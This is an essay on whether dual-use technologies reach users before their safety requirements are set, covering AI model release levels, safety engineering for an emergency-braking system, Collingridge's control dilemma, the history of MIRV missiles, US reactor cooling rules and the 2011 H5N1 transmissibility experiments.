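# Releasing Dual-Use Technology Before or After Its Safety Requirements Are Defined

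## What does it mean for a capability to come before its safety requirements?

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and in bombs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of gene therapy, where the same knowledge can also help someone engineer a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software that finds security flaws can help both the people who patch them and intruders. Developers of such a technology have to decide which uses to allow and what protections to require, and they can do so before they build it, while they build it, or after other people already have it. How that order affects risk has long been a question for weapons, reactors and biology, and it is now a pressing one for general-purpose AI, meaning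 models that can do many different tasks and that developers release without one intended task.

A capability is something a technology can do, whether or not anyone has decided what to use it for. A permitted use is a task, user or setting for which someone has expressly allowed a capability. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or avoid to keep an identified harm acceptably unlikely. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to meet a safety requirement, such as a content filter on a chatbot or a lock on a laboratory freezer.

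A capability comes before its safety requirements when people have access to it before anyone has written down, in a form that someone could check, which harms its safeguards must prevent and how reliably. The capability may still have safeguards. For example, a company may add a filter to its model because it seems prudent, without stating how often the filter is allowed to fail. The filter provides real protection, but nobody can establish whether it is good enough.

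Engineers and AI developers also mean different things by "capability". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) notes that in systems engineering the word means the ability to carry out a specified course of action given a set of requirements. By that definition, a capability without requirements is close to a contradiction. AI developers use the word for whatever a model turns out to be able to do, and a capability can come before its safety requirements only in this looser sense.

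### Degrees of release

Release means giving people access to a capability, and access comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative AI systems made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some chosen samples | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
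| Staged | Larger versions or wider access, step by step | Study misuse between stages, and stop | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Restrict functions, withdraw access | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes further training | Track users, limit their rate of use, cut them off | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's parameters, or weights | Very little; users can disable the filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
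| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Very little | BLOOM |

At each of these levels, the developer also chooses whom to admit. It can offer a hosted model to everyone or only to a few selected partners, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes trials with restricted access as a way to refine safeguards before a fully open release. If users reach the model through an interface that the developer controls, the developer can set rules of use, monitor activity and revoke access. Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access", according to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

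The sharpest break on the gradient comes when a model becomes open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this kind of release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open one. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. Solaiman reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

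A model may have several release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and the date when a particular kind of actor can run the model. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 when it announced the model, and published the weights eleven days later. It recommended at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, so many people who could download Kimi K3 could not run it. Any claim that safety requirements came "before release" has to specify which of these dates is meant.

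### The usual order in safety engineering

System safety engineering, the discipline behind the approval of aircraft and other machinery that can kill, starts from a purpose and ends with release. A manufacturer might want a car to hold its lane on country roads at a speed the driver has chosen. "The car shall keep to its lane at the set speed" is a functional requirement, meaning that it expresses what the customer wants. A car could meet this requirement perfectly and still run over a pedestrian standing in the lane. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) therefore separates safety from whether a system does what its makers intended, because a system can cause harm by doing exactly that.

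The remaining steps turn that possible collision into something an engineer can test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) records these steps in unusual detail for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera and radar. Its developers built it in a simulator and warn against using it in a real vehicle.

*Intended use.* The developers first fixed an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system has to behave properly. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow and covers only a rural single-lane road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

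A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A hazard analysis workshop identified two kinds for SMIRK. The first is that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The measure against this hazard creates the second, which is that SMIRK might brake for a "ghost", an animal or traffic cone it has mistaken for a person. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

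*Risk threshold.* Someone must then decide how much risk is too much. Khlaaf and West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or individual will bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. They take the distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that technologists should quantify risks and society should judge which are acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in routine living.

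This kind of threshold determines how reliable the safeguard must be. Suppose a hypothetical fleet of lane-keeping cars would encounter 10,000 pedestrians in their path each year, and the threshold permits five collisions. The brakes can then fail at most 0.05 per cent of the times they are needed. Engineers grade such targets using four Safety Integrity Levels, and this one falls in level 3, which covers failure rates from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

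SMIRK's *safety requirement* is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missing a pedestrian and braking for a ghost. The developers then put figures on the requirement. "Imminent" means less than four seconds from impact, in which a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres. Within 80 metres the detector must identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy, and within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7 per cent. That limit is far higher than the 0.05 per cent above, but the camera takes ten images a second, so missing a pedestrian in one image need not mean missing them altogether. The developers therefore also required that, in 99 per cent of runs of five images, the detector miss the pedestrian at most once.

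*Design, verification and release.* At this stage, the requirement begins to govern what the engineers build. Verification checks that the result meets its specifications, and validation checks that it serves its purpose where it will be used, without unacceptable risk. If a test fails, the engineers change the design and reassess the risk. A safety case then supports release by arguing from evidence, in a structured way, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment.

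Each step depends on the one before it. An engineer who does not know where the car will drive cannot list what it might hit, and without that list cannot set thresholds or test whether the car meets them.

### Three possible orders

Developers who put requirements first complete the chain on paper before they build, and release only what passes. At release, they know whether the product meets its stated targets, but not whether they thought of every hazard or whether buyers will keep to the permitted use. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover upright pedestrians, so a system could satisfy all of them without its makers knowing how it treats someone lying in the road.

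In the parallel order, requirements and design develop together. SMIRK was developed this way, though its tidy final documents might suggest otherwise. The team built prototypes to understand the problem, drafted a specification, held the hazard workshop, and then worked on the software and documents side by side. It fixed the requirements only once a minimal version ran. A formal inspection at that point added two requirements missing from earlier drafts: the detector had to recognise pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

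The uncertainty specific to putting capability first is whether a target reflects what safety requires or what the prototype could achieve. SMIRK has one target of each kind. The team checked the four-second limit against cars' braking distances. It took the 93 per cent accuracy target from a worked example in a published assurance method, and checked it by testing whether its own detector could reach it.

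When the capability comes first, people have the technology before anyone has settled its uses. On release day, its developers may know a great deal from performance tests about what it can do but not who will use it or for what, so the list of hazards is open-ended. Solaiman describes this situation in generative AI, where the same language model can correct grammar or write phishing messages, people are still discovering new uses and misuses, and the development of safety controls broadly lags behind that of the systems. People disagree about whether anyone could write an operational design domain for such a model.

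Whether a capability comes before its safety requirements can depend on who has access to it. A laboratory may discover an unplanned ability in a model that only its own staff can use, write requirements for that ability, and then release the model to the public. The staff had access to the capability before its requirements existed, while the public got access only afterward.

### Technology push and demand pull

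People sometimes build a technology before settling what it is for because it has become technically possible, rather than in response to a stated need. Economists and historians of innovation call this technology push. In the model of innovation that prevailed from the 1950s to the mid-1960s, discovery led to engineering, then to manufacture, and the search for buyers came near the end. The Open University's *5.4 Market (demand) pull* describes the reverse, demand pull, in which the market supplies the ideas and research has, in Rothwell's phrase, a "merely reactive role".

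Neither model survived as a general account. The Open University's *5.5 Third-generation innovation* quotes Mowery and Rosenberg's 1978 conclusion that both were extreme and atypical cases of an interaction between technical capabilities and market needs. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013) traces how later, multidimensional models incorporated the idea of demand. The two terms are still useful for describing particular cases, but historical evidence is needed to establish how strong the technology push was in any one of them, such as MIRV, the missile with several separately aimed warheads.

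Hazard analysis starts from a system's intended use. A project that answers a demand has an intended use from the beginning, but a project that follows technical possibility may produce a working capability before anyone has defined one. Demand alone does not produce safety requirements, however. The buyer of the lane-keeping car asked for a car that keeps its lane, and the pedestrian had no part in the sale and so no chance to ask for protection.

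### The control dilemma

Even a developer determined to write the requirements first may not know enough to do it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that the effects exist or are coming and can still change the technology. Both conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people know too little to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

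Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers could easily have altered the car, but no one could have predicted its effects on city air or social life. Decades later the effects were plain, but by then changing the car meant changing everything that had grown up around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. More diligence would not remove the early ignorance because, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life.

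Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, advised people to accept that they decide in ignorance and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is correctable, or "corrigible", when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can soon undo it. He regarded preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he found that make correction harder, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew them from cases that included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Many small units leave more room to change course than a few large ones, but they sacrifice economies of scale.

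Corrigibility, the ability to correct a technology after release, is separate from whether its safety requirements came before the capability. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it the day a fault appears, even if no one wrote requirements for it beforehand. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, however carefully it was specified.

Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and a developer cannot know early on how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so Collingridge's advice fails in the early period for which he meant it. Mistakes are inevitable, but they may be rare or trivial, so their inevitability does not justify every expense to guard against them. This is a strong objection to treating correctability as a complete substitute for prediction,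 but a weaker one to the more modest proposal, which Croy accepts, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

Croy also doubts that technologies divide neatly into those too new to predict and those too old to change. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the motor car in 1908, because people had eighty years of experience with cars. On this view, most technologies lie between these extremes, and people have to work out for each one how much they can specify in advance.

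## Does technical possibility drive deployment before anyone has set limits?

In April 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, testified at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on his security clearance. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He was explaining why his attitude to the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one. By 1951 physicists had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer doubted that the advisers would have taken the same tone if they had known of it. The Department of Energy has since released the full transcript, according to the Federation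 of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

Oppenheimer's testimony is the classic statement of technology push. It claims that people build before they debate and that a good enough design weakens their objections to building. Oppenheimer had inside knowledge of both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, but he was also defending his own record, and governments developed both weapons in haste. The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile strike several targets, allows a fuller test of these claims because participants and historians have argued in detail over what drove its development.

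### How MIRV works, and why it caused alarm

A long-range missile carries its nuclear warhead in a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The first missiles carried one each. Engineers then learned to put several on one missile and scatter them around a single target, an arrangement called MRV. A MIRV missile adds a last stage, or bus, with its own guidance and small engines. The bus releases one re-entry vehicle, adjusts its course and releases the next, so each warhead can head for a different target. Such a stage can also put several satellites into orbit from one rocket, so the technology is dual-use.

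The main objection to MIRV concerned the exchange ratio, the number of enemy missiles an attacker can expect to destroy with each missile it fires. Milton Leitenberg's case study *The Origin of MIRV* includes an estimate that one 50-kiloton warhead, accurate to about an eighth of a mile, has a 62 per cent chance of destroying a typical missile silo. If three such warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.38³, or about 5 per cent, which leaves about a 95 per cent chance of destroying the silo. At those odds, an attacker with one warhead per missile must use three missiles to destroy one. With three warheads per missile it needs only one, and with ten it can threaten three silos with a single missile. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, since the first explosion can destroy the warheads behind it, but it explains the fear that in a crisis each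 government would have a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them.

Scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, raised this objection in 1962 (Potter, 1977, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*), eight years before anyone deployed MIRV. MIRV fits Collingridge's control dilemma poorly because people foresaw its most serious effect while they could still have stopped it.

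### From proposal to deployment

Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a formerly secret history written at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the first proposals for multiple warheads to 1957. Early in 1958 a Pentagon committee listed them among the ways to overload a missile defence. The Navy chose the simpler MRV for its Polaris A-3 missile in 1959. In April 1960 the Able-Star rocket stage released several satellites from one platform, and Ruchonnet lists it as a predecessor of MIRV. The MIRV concept took shape in 1962. By then the Air Force was working on a new re-entry vehicle, the Mark 12, but its approved design had no independent guidance.

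The decisive year was 1964. During that autumn's budget review, the Pentagon decided to develop a MIRV version of the Mark 12 for Minuteman, the Air Force's silo-based missile. In November it directed the Navy's Special Projects Office to include MIRVs and better accuracy in the submarine missile that became Poseidon. The public heard about MIRV almost three years later, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described it to *Life* magazine in September 1967, according to Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*

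Minuteman III entered service in June 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed its first land-based MIRVs in 1974 or 1975. Leitenberg dates its first submarine MIRVs to 1978, while the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin date them to 1977 in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's collection *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016).

### York and Leitenberg on what drove MIRV

Herbert York, a physicist who had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, argued that engineers had set much of the pace of weapons development. In *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970), he described a contest largely inside the United States. American engineers designed missile defences, and American missile designers responded with multiple warheads, which created a new problem for the defence designers. Aiming each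 warhead separately made a missile more flexible and harder to stop, and gave engineers a better way to display their "technological virtuosity". York thought neither careful analysis nor Soviet provocation explained these early steps.

He gave a different reason for deployment, telling the senators that by 1965 Soviet work on missile defence had gone far enough that the United States felt compelled to react. The reaction far exceeded the threat, since the Soviet Union had about 70 interceptors around Moscow and the American programme would add around 5,000 warheads.

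York took the argument further in a 1972 report for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He traced MIRV to several programmes with separate purposes. One produced Transtage, the upper stage of the Titan III space launcher, which could deliver several satellites and was not designed for warheads. Because people and ideas moved between the programmes, York thought engineers would still have developed MIRV if officials had stopped any one of them. He also thought that more than one of the several arguments for deploying MIRV would have been enough on its own. He concluded that American missiles would have carried MIRVs by the early 1970s even if officials had blocked the process at several points.

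Leitenberg, an arms-control researcher writing in the 1980s, took this as a typical argument for a "technological imperative", the idea that a working weapon will inevitably be deployed, but York's claim was narrower. According to SIPRI's abstract of his report, strong political leaders could generally stop a major weapon at any stage, and MIRV was a special case because it was so closely tied to the arms race.

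Leitenberg replied that planners had wanted MIRV for explicit military reasons. His main evidence was the 1968 Senate testimony of John Foster, the Pentagon's research director. Foster said that planners in 1961–62 had identified more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. They developed the MIRV concept to cover those targets with fewer missiles, and found afterwards that it would also work against missile defences. McNamara also wanted MIRV because putting more warheads on each missile let him cover more targets while refusing to buy the many extra missiles the military wanted. Leitenberg accepted that Transtage may have helped advocates show that MIRV was feasible, but he denied that it was the cause. Soviet engineers had shown a roughly similar ability in the early 1960s, when their Venus probes ejected a second vehicle from a satellite in orbit, and this did not lead them to MIRV.

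Leitenberg also objected that York had treated developing a weapon and deploying it as a single decision. He concluded that technology makes deployment possible but doesn't supply the reasons for it, so a government can still decide against deploying a weapon it has developed. President Carter, for example, cancelled the B-1 bomber after years of development, and President Reagan revived it.

Leitenberg is right that deployment was a separate choice, but a military requirement cannot by itself refute technology push, because almost every weapon has a written requirement by the time it is deployed. A more useful test is whether planners wanted the result before engineers offered them a way to achieve it, and the two American missiles differ on this.

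In Foster's account of Minuteman, the shortage of missiles came before the MIRV concept, although engineers had already been proposing multiple warheads for several years. Poseidon's history is closer to Oppenheimer's description. In November 1963 the Navy received permission to define a missile that could get past the defences around cities. An Air Force contractor proposed separately aimed warheads the following summer, and within months the Pentagon had added striking hardened military targets to the missile's purposes. Leitenberg himself quotes this sequence from the historian Harvey Sapolsky, who found that officials described the change as insurance and that few people in the programme fully understood it.

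The armed services had reservations about MIRV. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in Krepon and colleagues' collection, describe a reluctant Air Force. Its Strategic Air Command disliked exchanging one powerful warhead for several weaker ones, and its staff saw that MIRV would undercut their case for more missiles. Many naval officers feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. Civilians in the Defense Secretary's office overcame the Air Force's resistance, partly by agreeing to fund a larger warhead as well. This history counts against the view that MIRV was deployed simply because it was technically possible.

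Ruchonnet gives York more support. He judged that either target coverage or penetrating defences alone would probably have led the United States to adopt MIRV. He worked at a weapons laboratory and considered MIRV fully justified, so his judgement is not neutral. He also noted that most of the evidence about pressures inside the government was never written down.

Officials kept giving the same reasons for MIRV after the conditions behind them had changed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences sharply, which removed much of the case for overwhelming them. According to Krepon, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators in 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if there were no Soviet missile defence. The MIRVs stayed in service anyway. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, recalled that officials "did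 not really consider giving them up". If a written rule had limited MIRVs to penetrating missile defences, they would have lost most of their justification within two years of entering service.

*Nuclear Strategy and the Development of Military Technology* (Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, 2010) gives an organisational explanation for why such programmes become hard to redirect, based on the US Navy's submarine missiles from 1955 to 1990. As the programme specialised, its routines narrowed the designs it could offer, and civilian control declined. By this account, political leaders have the most influence near the start of a programme.

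### Why testing made limits harder to verify

A treaty limit is useful only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. In the late 1960s, flight tests were the easiest stage for outsiders to observe in the development of MIRVs, missiles' multiple independently targeted warheads. A test missile travels thousands of kilometres and has to send its warheads along separate paths. The political scientist Ted Greenwood judged that American radars, satellites and ships could detect every long-range missile fired from a Soviet test site. Observers near the impact area could then see several warheads come down, so no inspector would have needed to enter Soviet territory.

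After successful tests, a government could build and install MIRVs out of sight. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told senators that several small warheads could replace one large one without changing the outside of the missile. To count them, an inspector would have to arrive at short notice and either open the re-entry vehicle or examine it at close range with something like X-rays. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse such inspections and doubted that the United States could accept them. York likewise told senators in 1970 that Americans could count Soviet missiles fairly confidently but could not tell how many warheads each one carried.

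Opponents of a ban on MIRV tests argued that it was already too late. The Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and Foster warned in 1969 that it might deploy them after ground tests alone. Krepon judges that these were forerunners of MIRV, not actual MIRVs. Still, Greenwood accepted that observers might mistake a MIRV test for an MRV test if the warheads landed close together. A ban on all tests with multiple warheads would have removed the ambiguity but also affected MRV missiles such as Polaris A-3, which the United States had deployed in 1964.

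In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon concludes that verification was not the main obstacle to a MIRV test ban. He writes that an official advisory committee under John J. McCloy told the Nixon administration it could monitor a ban without on-site inspections, but President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger chose not to seek one. They feared a fight with the Pentagon and Congress, and they wanted MIRVs to offset new missiles that the Soviet Union was producing at a rate of 200 to 300 a year. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Krepon rejects this because he thinks everyone involved knew what would follow.

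Testing also gave the two governments opposite interests. When negotiators met in Vienna for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States had tested its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the American proposal would have banned deployment but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling MIRVs. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment, which nobody could verify, but allowed testing, which the Soviet Union still needed. Each side proposed the limits that would restrict it least. Smith remarked that a cynic might suspect the two governments of cooperating to keep their MIRVs.

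### Potter's case that it was not too late

By 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union had both deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and most specialists believed the chance of a verifiable ban had passed. William Potter, then at Stanford University, called this belief a myth. He agreed that nobody could count the warheads inside deployed missiles, but pointed out that armed forces keep testing missiles after deploying them. They need regular launches to find faults that come with age and to stay confident that the missiles are accurate. The Air Force told Congress it had launched an average of 43 long-range missiles a year since 1961, and that a cut to between five and ten would reduce its confidence in them.

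Potter therefore proposed banning these later tests. Each side could watch for violations as it had watched development tests. He expected commanders to lose confidence in the untested MIRVs and press for single-warhead missiles, which they could still test. He would have applied the ban only to land-based missiles. Submarines are hard to find, so putting MIRVs on them gave a country more warheads that would survive a surprise attack, and he thought this might make a first strike less likely.

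A ban of this kind would have worked mainly through its effect on accuracy, which made MIRVs dangerous to silos. York had calculated that making a warhead three times as accurate compensates for making it 25 times less powerful. The ban would have done less to limit attacks on cities, which are much easier to hit. Potter acknowledged that a government content to threaten cities would have little reason to replace its MIRVs quickly, and that outsiders could not determine how many tests a commander needs to stay confident. A ban before 1970 could have kept an unproven weapon out of service, but by 1977 it could only have reduced trust in a proven one, over a period nobody could predict.

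Negotiators also used visible tests to decide which missiles to count towards a limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed to allow each side up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The United States insisted that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type should count. Inspectors therefore did not need to look inside the missiles, but the rule worked partly because the limit was so high that cheating offered little advantage. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force, as Arbatov and Dvorkin note in Krepon and colleagues' collection.

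Potter was therefore right that testing had not ruled out limits, but it had made them harder to reach. Before the tests, outside observation alone could have verified a ban, and each side would have given up only a weapon it did not yet have. Later limits depended on indirect counting rules or on slowly declining confidence, and they required governments to give up missiles already in their silos. The best time to set a verifiable limit on MIRV was after people understood the danger but before engineers had shown that the weapon worked.

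It is unclear whether anyone could have used that opportunity. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, regretted the refusal to ban MIRVs but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and the Soviet government, and Krepon's Arms Control Wonk essay cites no Soviet offer that would settle the matter. York's prediction that engineers would have found a way around any barrier is also untested, because nobody put one up. MIRV is also a single case, and people study it because governments deployed it. To learn how often technical possibility leads to deployment, one would also have to count the workable designs that governments did not deploy and the weapons they banned before wide use.

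## What happened where safeguards were specified after the capability was in use?

No regulator had to approve MIRV before it was deployed. Civil technologies often have a regulator, but it may still write the most important requirements years after people start using the technology. This happened in the United States with nuclear power stations, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and private human spaceflight. The nuclear industry grew too quickly for its regulator to keep up. Scientists had results from the pathogen experiments before the government had decided how to review such work. Congress told the spaceflight regulator to wait so that companies could gain experience.

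### Large reactors and untested emergency cooling

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civil nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. According to Walker and Wellock's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the AEC believed it could not yet write standards for every part of a reactor, because few power reactors had run and it wanted companies to try several designs. It therefore judged each application separately. A utility could start building before it had answered every safety question if the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would be safe.

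This procedure suited a handful of small plants. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Engineers had operating experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less, so they designed the new ones by extrapolation. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

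Larger reactors created a new safety problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency core cooling system floods it in time. In small plants, engineers trusted the containment building around the reactor to hold even a melted core. Large cores produce more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force accepted that a meltdown could breach containment. From then on, protecting the public depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had very little experience with.

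The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this kind of accident since the early 1960s. Weak management, a change of design and a shortage of money delayed it, and the AEC moved safety research funds to its favoured project, the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and its core was only a sixteenth as long. The tests did not prove that real emergency systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict that they would work.

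The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim criteria for emergency cooling, which in effect limited a reactor's heat output and would force some utilities to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC held public hearings on 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Daniel Ford, one of the critics, testified that he was astonished by how many people disagreed with the official position, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019).

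In December 1973 the AEC announced its final rule, which set a safety requirement that someone could check. Utilities had to show by calculation that, after a loss of coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). The rule came ten years after the Oyster Creek order and six years after the AEC had learned that it could not rely on containment.

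The rule turned out to be stricter than necessary. The AEC had needed a wide margin because it wrote the rule before it had the data. Years of further research showed that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than the required calculations predicted, so the rule had restricted some reactors unnecessarily and raised customers' electricity costs for about 15 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, revised the rule in the Federal Register (1988).

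### Three Mile Island and the cost of retrofits

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise what was happening and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. About 144,000 people temporarily left the area. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

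The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, which the operators made much worse. The AEC and the industry had expected a serious loss of coolant to begin with a large broken pipe. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC set up an office to do this only after the accident. It also tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and required changes to plants that were already running.

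The industry calls these changes backfits. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report to Congress by the federal auditor, GAO, gives utilities' figures for 35 of the older reactors. By the end of 1982, backfits had cost about $58 million per reactor, including $15 million for changes prompted by the Three Mile Island accident, and the utilities expected to spend another $37 million on each. If these reactors were typical, the industry had spent roughly $5 billion. Oyster Creek's backfits had cost $136 million, twice the plant's original contract price, though inflation accounts for part of the difference and General Electric had sold the plant at a loss. The owner of Indian Point 1, near New York City, closed the reactor rather than pay for the changes the AEC ordered in 1973.

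Not all of this spending resulted from late requirements. GAO examined $343 million of retrofits at seven reactors and found that 35 per cent of the money went on meeting rules or commitments that already applied to the plants. Another 23 per cent corrected possible design faults, and 39 per cent paid for precautions beyond those previously required. Some of the changes did little good, and one revised test for emergency diesel generators made the generators less reliable. Until the 1980s the NRC's staff had usually imposed such changes without analysing whether they would improve safety, and utilities complied because delay cost more. In October 1985 the NRC adopted a rule requiring a documented analysis before it imposed such changes.

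In a later report, GAO attributed the cancellation of more than 100 planned reactors to a series of events that began with the 1973–74 recession and culminated in the Three Mile Island accident. Late safety rules alone therefore do not explain why the nuclear industry stopped growing.

Neither the cooling rule nor the retrofits set a limit on the risk a whole plant could impose on its neighbours. Engineers had no method for calculating that risk before October 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. That month, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, published the first estimate of it for American reactors. The NRC's advisory committee called for numerical goals two months after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC proposed some in 1982, began testing them in 1983 and adopted a final version in August 1986.

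Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying from cancer. Americans' annual risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal limited the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year. By the time the United States had an official figure of the kind Chauncey Starr had proposed, more than 80 reactors were in operation there, and no utility had applied to build a new one since 1978. The goals were not binding, but NRC staff used them to develop guidelines for judging later retrofits.

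### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom infected humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. The researchers wanted to know which mutations might let bird flu start a pandemic, so that health agencies could watch for them. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might use the published method to make a weapon.

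The US government had no special procedure for weighing the risks of the influenza experiments before it funded them. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the methods. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which lasted a year. They already had their result by then, whereas the biologists who paused some genetic engineering before the 1975 Asilomar conference did so before running the experiments that worried them. In March the advisers changed their minds after the researchers clarified their data, and both papers appeared in full within months. Later rules could restrict further experiments, but the methods were already public.

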